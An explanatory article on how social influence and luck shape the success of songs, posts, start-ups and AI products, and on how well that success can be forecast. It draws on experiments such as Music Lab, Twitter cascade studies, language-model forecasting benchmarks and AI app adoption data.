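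The petitions had too few initial signatures to appear on the site's list of popular petitions, so the experiment measured only the effect of seeing a larger count. Van de Rijt and colleagues point out that a successful petition would normally also reach more people, and that friends' signatures would probably count for more than strangers'. Exposure seems to matter in other settings. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*, a field experiment with economists looking for academic jobs in 2022–23, found that publicising their papers on Twitter helped their careers.

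Negative signals may spread less well than positive ones. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues with more than 100,000 comments on a discussion site. They gave some new comments an extra positive vote and others a negative one. The positive vote led to more positive votes. The negative vote also attracted more negative votes, but other users offset them with positive ones, so those comments ended up no worse off.

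### When quality catches up

An early advantage can affect later choices and still fade. Van de Rijt gives a test for whether an inferior option, A, can keep its lead. Suppose a fraction x of people so far have chosen A, and the next person chooses it with probability f(x). If f(x) is at least as large as x, A's share will hold steady or grow. If f(x) is smaller than x, A's share will tend to fall, even though its popularity still makes people more likely to choose it.

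For example, suppose only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the early choosers did. If later people compromise between their own taste and the crowd's, so that f(x) is halfway between 0.15 and x, the next group will choose A 55% of the time. Social influence is strong here, since 55% is far more than 15%, but A's overall share still falls because 55% is less than 95%. The people after them see that lower share and choose A even less often. In the long run A's share returns to 15%, wherever it started.

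This test also explains why the urn and Arthur's model are so unpredictable. In the urn, the probability of drawing red next equals red's current share, so f(x) = x and nothing pulls the share back. In Arthur's model, f(x) jumps to 1 once the lead is large enough. Real markets behave like either model only if people respond strongly enough to popularity, and van de Rijt argues that they usually don't.

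He reanalysed six sets of experiments and found that inferior options tended to lose their lead in all of them. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They agreed with a unanimous wrong answer 37% of the time. When a single person had given the right answer, this fell to 9%, so the error could not have sustained itself.

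Van de Rijt's reanalysis of Music Lab bears most directly on the case for unpredictability. It found that later participants chose more in line with quality, as measured by the songs' ranking among independent listeners. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the songs' ranking in each half with that independent ranking. In experiment 1, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 he calculated for people choosing without social influence. In experiment 2, where the popularity signal was stronger, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still below the 0.75 for people choosing without influence. The correlation increased in 15 of the 16 worlds.

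He found the same tendency in the experiment with the inverted ranking. The inversion had favoured the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs whose positions were swapped, and in all 20 that song's lead shrank. Although the best song had restarted at the bottom of the list, later participants downloaded it slightly more often than the worst song in one world (75 downloads to 74) and much more often in the other (99 to 58). *Leading the Herd Astray* reports that most false popularity became real. Both accounts can be right if false popularity raised downloads for a while but was too weak to last.

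None of these experiments continued until shares stopped changing, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people. Participants answered seven questions with two options each, such as which of two pieces of modern art they preferred. When people chose on their own, 31% to 41% picked the less popular option. He then showed other participants false counts in which that option had about 93% of earlier choices. At first roughly half of them chose it, but by the end the option people preferred on their own had a majority on all seven questions.

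The results weaken the claim that social influence lets bad products win, but they have less effect on the claim that it makes success hard to forecast. Van de Rijt accepts that influence made market shares in Music Lab unpredictable, and disputes only that it can permanently put bad products ahead of good ones. Someone forecasting how many people will use a product needs to predict its share as well as its rank. For example, a song that always ranks first might get 8% of downloads in one world and 20% in another.

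Correction can also be slow. In the example where A's natural share is 15%, the gap between its actual and natural share halves only when the number of choices quadruples, because each new choice changes the share by less as the total grows. If A has 95% after 100 choices, it will still have about 55% after 400 and 35% after 1,600. Many products would be obsolete before their market shares finished correcting.

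Success is hardest to predict when products are nearly equal in quality. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) examines choices between two options when one is only slightly more popular. People often favour the leader even then, and the market can lock in if this preference outweighs the difference in quality. If the preference is weaker, the market corrects itself. A modest amount of social influence can therefore decide which of two very similar products succeeds, but not prevent a clearly better one from succeeding.

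The other condition for correction is that people can easily find the less popular options. In another part of his experiment, van de Rijt showed participants only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the participant had no other choice. The inferior option now locked in on two of the seven questions, because fewer and fewer people saw the better one.

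The Music Lab data also suggest this mechanism. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed them in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that popularity affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. With 48 songs on one page, a good song at the bottom of the list had a reasonable chance of being found. In a market with thousands of products, most people will never try most of them, so an early lead could last much longer.

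## How much of success could be known beforehand

In the Music Lab experiment, the same songs became popular to different degrees in separate groups of listeners, but this doesn't establish how accurate forecasts of a real market could be. A forecast can fail because the outcome is inherently unpredictable or because the forecaster lacks information they could have had.

The formula that Martin and colleagues use for the best possible R² separates the two. It rests on a model in which an item's success is

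s = f(q) + ε.

Here f(q) is the average success of items with quality (or "skill") q, and ε is luck, which averages zero and is unrelated to quality.

Suppose a product's success is the roll of a fair die plus a bonus, which is 0 for half of products and 6 for the rest. The bonus accounts for 76% of the variance in success and the die for 24%. A forecaster who can't see the bonuses can explain none of the variance, while one who can see them can explain 76%. The first forecaster misses that 76% through ignorance, and both miss the remaining 24% because it is luck.

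Luck in this sense can have ordinary causes. A post may take off because a celebrity happened to be online when it appeared. That counts as luck if nobody could have known beforehand that the celebrity would be online then.

### Predicting retweets

To see how much a well-informed forecaster could explain, Martin and colleagues studied Twitter, which had unusually complete records. They collected 852 million tweets that 51 million users posted in February 2015, all linking to popular English-language websites. They tried to predict the size of each tweet's *cascade*, meaning how many times people would retweet it. Fewer than 3% of cascades reached ten retweeters. The researchers trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last, using only information available before each tweet.

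The content of a tweet was almost useless for predicting its success. The website it linked to, its subject, its time of posting and the past success of the same link together gave an R² well below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave close to 0.2. Adding the user's past success, measured by the average number of retweets for up to 200 earlier tweets, raised R² to 0.42. It reached 0.48 on a restricted set of 183 million tweets for which every feature was available.

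Past success alone predicted almost as well as all the features together, which Martin and colleagues take as a sign that much of the remaining variation is luck. But the features may all have missed the same thing. For instance, the researchers judged a tweet's topic mainly from the words in the linked page's title, which is a poor way to judge the quality of the content.

A forecast can legitimately use a user's past success, because it is known before the new tweet appears. Past success is less helpful for explaining why things succeed, since it may have been partly luck. Newcomers have no such record, so a forecast for them would have to rely on the weaker features.

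### Repeating the same cascade

A real tweet spreads only once, so Martin and colleagues also built a simulation of Twitter in which they could run each cascade 1,000 times. It had 7 million users, a few of them with enormous followings. They represented quality by the *reproduction number*, a term from epidemiology for the average number of new people each person passes something on to. With reproduction numbers between 0.2 and 0.3, the average cascade was about as large as on the real Twitter.

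When all products had the same quality, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could still reach an R² of about 0.93, because the cascades started from users with very different followings and the forecaster knew who those users were.

The ceiling fell to 0.60 when reproduction numbers varied by 15% around an average of 0.2, even though the forecaster still knew each product's number exactly. Martin and colleagues think this is probably because variation produces more products with high reproduction numbers, whose cascades are larger but much more erratic.

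A simpler process shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each share leads to R further shares on average, with the actual number following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. A cascade that starts from one share then has

mean size = 1/(1 − R), and variance = R/(1 − R)³.

Raising R from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the mean by 4, from 1.25 to 5, and the variance by 256, from 0.39 to 100.

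Suppose that half of all posts start with one share and half with nine, because some people have larger followings. If R is 0.2 for every post, a forecaster who knows the starting numbers can reach an R² of at most 0.93. If one post in ten has an R of 0.8 instead, the maximum drops to 0.65, even if the forecaster also knows which posts those are. The posts with the higher R add some variation that the forecaster can predict, but proportionally more that comes from luck.

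Variety among posts can raise the ceiling as well as lower it. If every post started with five shares and had an R of 0.2, a forecaster couldn't tell the posts apart and the ceiling would be 0. Giving one post in ten an R of 0.8 would raise the ceiling to 0.38. So the effect of variety depends on how much the forecaster could already explain without it.

Martin and colleagues then simulated a forecaster with imperfect knowledge. With a reproduction number of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in estimating that number rose from 20% to 30%. The simulated products were all identical, and anyone who knew that could have ignored the faulty estimates. The result must therefore apply to a forecaster who relies on them, as people usually have to when products differ.

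Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are not far from what they achieved on real Twitter data, where they explained just under half of the variance. They expect lower limits in other complex social systems where data are harder to obtain. Their simulations make such a limit plausible but don't establish its value. The simulated limits range from below 0.6 to above 0.9 depending on the settings, and the artificial network left out features of real ones, such as tight clusters of friends and people's limited attention.

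### After the first few shares

Forecasts become much more accurate once something has begun to spread. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 150,572 photos that Facebook users had reshared at least five times. After the fifth reshare, they predicted whether each photo would reach ten. About half did, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. This is how often their predictions were right with different kinds of information.

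| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Content of the photo and caption | 55.8% |
| The person or page that posted it | 63.7% |
| Timing of the first reshares and views | 78.0% |
| Everything together | 79.5% |

The predictions got better as photos spread further. It was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with 5 would reach 10. But the first few reshares were a poorer guide to final size among photos that eventually passed 1,000 reshares than among those that passed 100.

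Cheng and colleagues also found 983 photos that people had uploaded separately many times. Copies of the same photo spread very unequally, with one or a few typically getting most of the reshares. This resembles Music Lab, but the early reshares made the outcome fairly predictable. Given ten copies of a photo, the model picked the one that would grow largest 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

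The differences in success between copies can't come from the content, but they weren't all luck either. Some uploaders had far more followers than others, which a forecaster could have known beforehand. The most successful copy was also twice as likely to be among the first fifth of uploads as among the last fifth. These differences therefore limit the accuracy of forecasts based on content alone more than that of forecasts that also use the uploader and the timing.

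Early spread also helps predict success on other sites. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a 2025 review, describes a study by Shulman and colleagues of the music site Last.fm, the photo site Flickr, the book site Goodreads and Twitter. The speed of early spread accounted for almost all of the predictability they found.

Forecasts from early data may work because of cumulative advantage, as they do in the Pólya urn. They may also work because a fast start can reveal appeal that the forecaster had failed to measure. We would expect good forecasts under either explanation, so we can't use their accuracy to determine which one is right.

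Zhou and colleagues warn that early data on new AI models can also be too sparse to be useful. Their method therefore starts before launch, using facts such as which organisation made the model and the histories of similar releases, then revises the forecast as data arrive. It was more accurate than standard adoption curves at forecasting both single numbers and the range of outcomes.

### Doubts about the ceiling

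A model's poor forecasts don't prove that better ones are impossible. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, a 2026 study of more than 100,000 court cases, makes this point about its own results. Some of the uncertainty in a case comes from things missing from the public record, such as private negotiations and unfiled evidence. Richer information could only improve the forecasts, so the measured predictability is a minimum. Likewise, the 0.48 on Twitter is a lower bound on what forecasters could achieve with those data.

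Martin and colleagues infer that at least some of the errors in predicting individual Twitter cascades come from randomness in how tweets spread. They cite an earlier study whose predictions were almost perfectly right on average, with an R² of 0.98, but accounted for only about a third of the variation between individual cascades.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because forecasters who know little can also be right on average. Suppose half the coins in a bag have two heads and half have two tails. Someone who gives every toss a 50% chance of heads will be right on average, even though anyone who inspected each coin first could predict every toss.

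It is also hard to speak of a single ceiling because R² depends on which items are in the sample. In the simple example with an R of 0.2 for every post, the ceiling was 0.93 when half of the posts started with one share and half with nine. Among only the posts that started with nine, the ceiling is 0, even though posts spread in the same way and the forecaster knows just as much about each one.

Martin and colleagues acknowledge that R² is sensitive to extreme cases, and say that a different task, such as predicting which cascades will be most popular, might have a different limit.

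Hofman and colleagues later showed how much such choices matter. They reanalysed the same Twitter data with a single model that used only the user's past success, but varied which tweets they included and how they scored the predictions. A researcher who kept only some of the tweets, and measured how well the model ranked successful ones above unsuccessful ones, could have called the predictions "extremely accurate". Another who calculated R² on all the tweets would have reported 60% of the variance as unexplained. They say that, apart from some special cases, finding the theoretical limit on predicting a complex social system is still an open problem.

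### AI systems as forecasters of success

Recent tests of whether language models can pick successes have had mixed results. The models ought to help if forecasts fail largely because forecasters know too little, since they can read a whole product description and have learned a great deal about what people like.

The evidence most favourable to forecasting concerns start-ups. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine language models could predict which company founders would succeed from their anonymised career histories. It compared the models by precision, the share of a forecaster's picks that turn out well. The market as a whole has a precision of 1.9%, and leading venture capital firms achieve 2.9 times that. DeepSeek-V3 achieved more than six times the market's precision, and most of the other models also beat the human benchmarks.

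The comparison with investors is loose. According to *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026), 9% of the founders in the benchmark's public data succeeded, so the models were choosing from a pool with a higher share of successes than investors face. Precision also does not measure how many successes a forecaster misses. On the other hand, the written profiles leave out some original data, such as exact bands of company size, so the models might have done better with the full records.

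*PHBench* (2026) reported a less favourable result. It tested whether launches on the website Product Hunt predict which start-ups will raise a Series A, usually their first large round of venture funding. Predictions were scored by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.01 for a random one here, because around 1% of the start-ups succeeded. The best of three Gemini language models scored 0.034, and a simple statistical baseline scored 0.044. Both were better than chance but far from reliable. The sample contained only 53 successes, so the difference between the two scores may be due to chance.

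Both the language models and the best specialised model did much worse on launches from 2023–24 than on those from 2020–21. *PHBench* links this to the falling share of start-ups that succeeded, but that share fell only two- or threefold, from 1.2% to between 0.4% and 0.7%, while the specialised model's score fell 42-fold between 2021 and 2024. What predicted success in one period may have stopped predicting it in the next, though some of the drop could be noise because so few start-ups succeeded.

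The cause of failed forecasts is a little clearer for scientific papers. *FAME* (2026) found that language models could not reliably tell high-impact papers from ordinary ones. The researchers then built a method that measures how well a paper fits where its field is heading. Giving the models these scores substantially improved their predictions, so at least part of the original failure came from missing information rather than luck.

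Tests on past successes can also mislead because the model's training data may include the outcome. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' judgments of how popular something is closely follow how often it appears in their training data. A model that appears to predict a famous product's success may therefore be repeating information from its training. Telling the model to disregard the outcome doesn't solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment in which models told to treat a known outcome as unknown still forecast very differently from models that had no information about it.

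The safest test uses outcomes that don't exist yet. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) did this with 30 live Kickstarter projects. Language models compared every pair of projects and ranked them all by how much money they would raise. The researchers recorded the rankings before the campaigns ended. The sums raised differed by orders of magnitude, yet even people with relevant experience found the task difficult.

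AI systems have caught up with skilled humans at answering general questions about future events over the past year or so. In Metaculus tournaments, a team of the ten best AI systems competes with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions that are still open. The AI team trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reported a gap of 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points that summer. Neither of the last two gaps was statistically significant, although four of the professionals outscored every individual AI system in the summer.

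The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports a similar result. Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable on the institute's benchmark from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of forecasting. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Metaculus's comparison avoids the problem because its professionals answer the same questions as the AI systems at about the same time.

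Another difficulty with the ForecastBench result is that some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 forecasters with those prices and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that none beat them. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median. On these questions, matching a superforecaster may require little more than staying close to the price.

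A typical question in the Metaculus tournament was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, for which earlier quarters are a good guide. Answering it is much closer to forecasting from early data than to choosing the next success from thousands of untried products, so these results don't show that AI can now predict which products will succeed. People and AI systems may also agree because they rely on the same news and prices, so their agreement doesn't show that both have reached a limit.

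### Separating luck from lack of skill

The cleanest way to measure luck is to run the same market more than once. Let S₁ and S₂ be a product's success in two independent runs with the same starting conditions. Quality is the same in both, but the luck is different, so only quality can make the two results agree. The correlation between them is

corr(S₁, S₂) = Var(f(q)) / Var(S),

which is exactly the highest R² that a forecast made in advance can achieve on average. Nobody has to measure quality, or even know what it consists of. If two runs have a correlation of 0.5 and a forecaster scores 0.3, luck accounts for 0.5 of the variance and the forecaster's lack of skill for 0.2.

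Games make such reruns easy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to study AI forecasters. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to see the range of outcomes, or change one thing and see what difference it makes. The institute aims to test forecasts of cause and effect, but the same replays could show how close a forecaster comes to the best possible score.

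Forecasters can't rerun history, so falling short of a supposed limit on accuracy doesn't prove that the limit is real, although regularly beating it would disprove it. The case for a limit would be stronger if teams with different data and methods kept stopping at about the same score, though they might all be missing the same information.

A company could get a rough estimate of how much a product's success depends on luck by launching it in several countries at once and comparing the results. If people in one country saw what was popular in another, the results would be too similar and the company would underestimate luck. If tastes differed between the countries and the company hadn't measured those differences, it would mistake them for luck and overestimate it.

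## Whether AI applications spread the way songs do

Nobody has rerun the market for an AI application as the Music Lab researchers reran one for songs. But researchers can still examine which parts of the process that made songs unpredictable also operate when people choose AI products. Some do, but AI products also have prices, test scores and corporate buyers, which the 48 songs did not, and some of these make the winner easier to predict.

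### Copying others when quality is hard to judge

People have most reason to follow a crowd when they can't tell for themselves which product is good. On GitHub, users can star a project to bookmark or endorse it publicly. Three out of four of the 791 software developers surveyed in *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Valente, 2018) said they considered how many people had starred a project before using or contributing to it.

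In field experiments, however, extra popularity did not detectably increase later downloads. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, gave stars to 100 randomly chosen packages out of 622 new packages of reusable Python code. For 75 packages, the median gain was 19 stars. For the other 25, they also bought stars from a vendor, and the median gain was 69. Downloads did not rise detectably in either group over the following months. In a second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 randomly chosen packages 100 times. Later downloads of these packages were no higher than downloads of 19,102 others.

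These are the closest software equivalents of Music Lab's false rankings, but they had the opposite result. Shen and Sood suggest that developers have good reason to look past a package's popularity, because a bad package leaves them with broken programs and security holes. Many developers also know that stars can be bought.

The experiments don't rule out some influence, though. The interventions were small, and none of the packages reached GitHub's list of trending projects, so the researchers tested how people react to a number, not what happens when popularity brings more exposure. The download counts go into a public database that many developers may never consult. The second experiment could rule out a rise of more than about 73% in average downloads. It would have detected an effect as large as the one on Kickstarter, where early donations more than doubled later ones, but it might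 have missed a smaller effect on the average.

Shen and Sood also warn that developers increasingly let coding agents choose and install packages. An agent might not inspect a package as a careful developer would, and nobody knows yet how much a package's popularity affects an agent's choice.

Companies also copy one another, but they may copy successful firms rather than the majority. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) compares these two habits in a computer model of 1,000 firms. Each firm watches about four others, and a typical firm adopts a new technology once 70% of those it is watching have it. At the start, 1% of firms have it. When firms counted everyone they watched, a typical firm needed three of its four to adopt first, and the technology barely spread, with a median final adoption of 1.2%. When they counted only the firms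 outperforming them, adoption took off in at least 99% of runs, because that group may be a single firm, so one successful adopter can be enough.

The model is meant to explain a mechanism, not to forecast, and it assumes that adopters earn ten times the average return of other firms. Under that assumption, copying successful firms spreads something that works, which makes the winner easier to predict. If some firms had succeeded for unrelated reasons, copying them would spread whatever they happened to be using.

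### Charts, news and the first million users

Music Lab's results were most unequal when the page listed the most-downloaded songs first. AI products are also ranked in lists like this. Hugging Face lets users sort models by downloads or likes, and Wu and colleagues point out that models near the top are easier to discover and more likely to be reused. App stores publish charts, and journalists write about the apps at the top.

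The Chinese company DeepSeek released its AI assistant on 10 January 2025, according to Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Two weeks later, the app ranked 31st on the US App Store. It reached first place within a couple of days, and Economy Middle East reported that more than 80% of its downloads had come in the previous seven days. Sensor Tower (2025) estimated that the app had over 23 million downloads in its first 19 days, more than twice as many as ChatGPT's app over the same span.

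The surge of DeepSeek's app upset a widely held view that American companies were well ahead. Luck was at most part of the explanation, since the app was free and DeepSeek claimed that its model rivalled the best closed ones. Someone who had tested the app in mid-January could have expected it to do well. Its jump from 31st to first looks more like the result of exposure, but quality, news coverage and chart position all pushed it up, so we can't tell how far it would have risen on quality alone.

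OpenAI's forecasts for two of its products were wrong in opposite directions. Before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, some of its staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the number passed a million within five days, according to an account in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). In a later interview quoted by Willison (2025), John Schulman, one of the company's founders, said he had expected a following but not mainstream popularity. His colleague Sandhini Agarwal said staff worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising they could be. If so, part of the error came from ignorance rather than luck, and a trial with a few hundred outsiders might have reduced it.

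Almost three years later OpenAI expected too much of Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. When it launched the app in late September 2025, it said its new model might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", a reference to the model behind the first ChatGPT. Broderick and Bumas report in *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since* that the app topped the App Store after four days, even though new users needed an invitation, and passed a million downloads a day later. By January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and in March OpenAI announced that it was closing the app. That month Sora averaged 4.7 million monthly users, compared with 7.8 million for its Chinese rival Kling AI, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026).

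ChatGPT and Sora both reached their first million in about five days, with Sora slightly quicker, so a forecast based on that number would have ranked them in the wrong order. Forecasts from early data worked well for Facebook photos, but a photo's total reshares can only rise, whereas an app has to keep its users. A download count includes everyone who tried the app once and never came back. The share of first-week users still active a month later would probably be a better early signal.

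### Products that need other users

A product has a *network effect* if it becomes more useful as more people use it. Network effects differ from imitation because the newcomer is responding to a real benefit. They also cause lock-in in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

OpenAI wanted Sora to become a social network, so its appeal would have depended partly on who else was there. If each person's enjoyment of such an app is 4x, where x is the share of their friends who use it, and the effort of using it reduces that by 1, they will stay when x is above 0.25. An app that opens with 30% of a circle of friends will then keep growing, while an identical one that opens with 20% will lose its users. Strong network effects therefore make the winner very hard to predict near the threshold, where the outcome depends on small accidents of timing and publicity, but easy to predict well above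 it.

Sora's decline is equally consistent with this account and with people getting bored of AI videos, and download figures can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Most AI applications have weaker network effects. A chatbot doesn't answer questions any better because the user's friends have it too. Popularity can help indirectly, since a popular coding agent attracts more tutorials and extensions and earns its maker more money to spend on the next model. But in JetBrains' surveys, Claude Code went from the same share as Cursor to more than three times Cursor's share within months, so any such benefits were not enough to protect the established tools.

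Links between whole technologies could matter more. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models a network of technologies in which the growth of each one expands the market for its neighbours. When investment is too high, or growth spills over too strongly, the model produces chaotic booms and busts, in which tiny differences at the start can lead to very different paths. The model is theoretical, so it shows how such cycles could arise but not that AI is in one. It also predicts only how large a technology's market becomes, not which product wins.

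### Quality that buyers can measure

Music Lab's listeners could choose songs based only on their own taste and other people's choices. Buyers of AI models also have published test results, which predict a good deal.

The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from nearly all the major companies. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, combined its weekly records from February 2024 to October 2026 with independent test scores. In their model of demand, if versions A and B have the same price and other features, then

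share of A / share of B = e^(θ(k_A − k_B)).

Here k is a version's measured ability, in standard deviations across the models on sale, and θ is how strongly buyers respond to ability. The estimated θ is 2.74, so a version one standard deviation better than another gets about 15 times the share, and one that is half a standard deviation better gets about four times the share.

Test results are therefore very useful to a forecaster who has them on release day. Before then, because a model's share depends so steeply on its ability, misjudging that ability by 0.3 standard deviations would put the forecast of its share off by a factor of 2.3.

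Leads are also short. The typical leading version loses half of its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival companies take about four-fifths of what it loses. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, but it lost three-quarters of that share within a month of Anthropic releasing a newer version.

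It is therefore fairly safe to predict that today's leading version will fade. Zhang and colleagues even derive a rate for it:

weekly rate of decline = θ × (1 − s) × g,

where s is the version's average share and g is the weekly growth in ability of the models on sale. Across twelve kinds of use, this matched the actual declines well on average, including those of versions released after the period they used to estimate θ. But they measured g over the same period as the declines, and a real forecaster would have to predict it. The formula also gives no clue as to which company will release the next leader. That uncertainty is unlike the luck in Music Lab, because the company itself usually knows months ahead how good its next model is.

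A company's success is easier to forecast than the success of a single version. The same researchers estimate that the ability a developer carries over into its next versions loses roughly 40–50% of its value in a year, while a single version loses about 96%.

Test scores alone don't determine which models developers use, however. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that in spring 2025 developers on OpenRouter used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost more and scored lower on a coding test (60.4% against 72.9%). This was partly because Google was limiting use of the free version of its new model. Fradkin also suggests that Claude's brand, its fit with particular coding tools, or qualities that the tests missed may have helped.

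How much ability matters also depends on the use. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier data, an extra standard deviation of ability multiplied a version's share by about 20 in programming but by less than two in trivia. A leading version's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in 29 weeks in role-play, while in translation they found no decline over the first year. Buyers may care most about measured ability where they can check the results, as they can by running a program. Role-play only partly fits this explanation, because leading versions keep their share longer there than in programming, yet in the earlier data an extra standard deviation of ability still multiplied share by about nine.

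Forecasters can also know prices in advance, but buyers' response to price has been unsteady. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2025, at an average of $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of text), while open-weight models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American companies had only 23% of the traffic. The two figures don't cover exactly the same models, but a 2025 forecast that assumed these buyers cared little about price would have been badly wrong a year later.

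Close competition makes the winner harder to predict, even when quality decides it. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measures concentration in the market for running language models by adding up the squares of competitors' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The figure fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized competitors to about five. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, report a similar change among open-weight models on OpenRouter, where two DeepSeek models had over half of the use in late 2024 and no model had more than a quarter a year later.

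### Switching products, or using several

In Arthur's model, each person chooses one technology and never reconsiders. But a developer on OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of code, and ordinary users of AI assistants can try another product without giving up the first. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 survey, found that 82.4% of 170 active users had two or more assistants, and the average was 2.8. The paper acknowledges that its sample was unusually tech-savvy.

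People who use several products can compare them, which should reduce the value of an early lead. In Music Lab, the older participants listened to more songs each, and their market seemed more predictable. But when people use several products, forecasters can't assume that one product's gain is another's loss, as they could if everyone used a single assistant. Of three model releases Fradkin examined, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly took use away from an existing model, its own predecessor.

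Switching is harder for some consumers than for developers. Their past conversations and the personalisation built on them don't move easily to another company's product. Some people also grow attached to a particular model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately withdrew the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at coding and creative writing, but Platformer reported that the change set off the largest user backlash in the company's history, and OpenAI soon restored access to GPT-4o. Test scores would have been a poor guide to that reaction, and OpenAI evidently hadn't expected it, despite having far more data than any outside forecaster.

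Market shares have still shifted despite these ties. In the year to early 2026, Gemini's share among chatbot apps rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's rose from 1.6% to 15.2%, according to figures from the research company Apptopia that Fortune (2026) published.

### Products that arrive with an audience

When Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the Music Lab experiment, they found that popularity affected which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If AI products work the same way, luck mainly affects how much exposure a product gets, so it matters much less for a company that can put its product in front of a billion people.

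Google is the obvious example. Its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in October 2025 and passed 1 billion in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). It is the company's 14th product to reach that size, after others such as Search, Gmail and Android (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'*). A forecast of a billion users would have been fairly safe in October 2025, because Gemini was already about two-thirds of the way there and Google had many places to promote it.

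User totals don't show how many people came to Gemini through Google's other products, however, and Gemini's models were also improving. A large audience has not been enough in coding tools. Google's Antigravity gained no ground between JetBrains' two surveys, and GitHub Copilot lost some, although its owner, Microsoft, also makes one of the most widely used code editors. A company with a billion users can very likely get millions of people to try its product, but it has less control over whether they keep using it.

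At work, people often use whatever their employer has bought. Corporate buyers can compare products more carefully than most individuals, and once a company has built a model into its systems and tested the result, it has reason to keep using it. Zhang and colleagues expect such customers to move to new versions more slowly than OpenRouter's customers do. This makes adoption easier to forecast after the contract is signed.

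Before then, adoption can be harder to forecast, because a few large decisions average out less than many small ones. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 30% chance of choosing a product and decide independently. Adoption will almost always be between 29% and 31%. If ten companies with 1,000 employees each decide instead, with the same 30% chance, the product has a 15% chance of getting at least half of the employees and a 3% chance of getting none. Real individuals do influence each other, so their choices are less predictable than in this example. But a market doesn't necessarily become easier to forecast when purchasing departments choose instead of individuals.

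### How much the cases prove

Stories such as ChatGPT's and Sora's are weak evidence about how predictable AI products are in general, because people remember surprises and forget the launches that went roughly as expected. If forecasters got within a factor of two for 98% of 1,000 launches, they would still miss on 20, which is more than enough examples to make launches look unpredictable. Records of what people expected are also often poor. The ChatGPT bets, for example, come from one employee's account, published a year after the launch.

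An app store could produce much better evidence by dividing its users at random into several groups and showing each group a chart based only on that group's downloads. This would repeat the Music Lab experiment with real apps. If the same apps rose in every group, most of their success would come from things that a forecaster could in principle know. News and conversations would spread between groups and make their results more similar, so the test would understate the role of luck. The store could also promote a random selection of new apps for a week and measure how long the advantage lasted.

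Shen and Sood propose a cheaper experiment in which coding agents choose between packages while researchers vary the star counts shown for each package. The experiment would not deceive any human users, and researchers could repeat it thousands of times.

### Which AI markets resemble Music Lab

Among AI applications, free consumer entertainment apps spread most like songs. People find them through charts and friends, and whether a video or story is good is a matter of taste. Forecasts made before launch about which of these apps will succeed deserve little confidence, and Sora's example suggests that even a very strong first week is not a reliable sign of lasting success.

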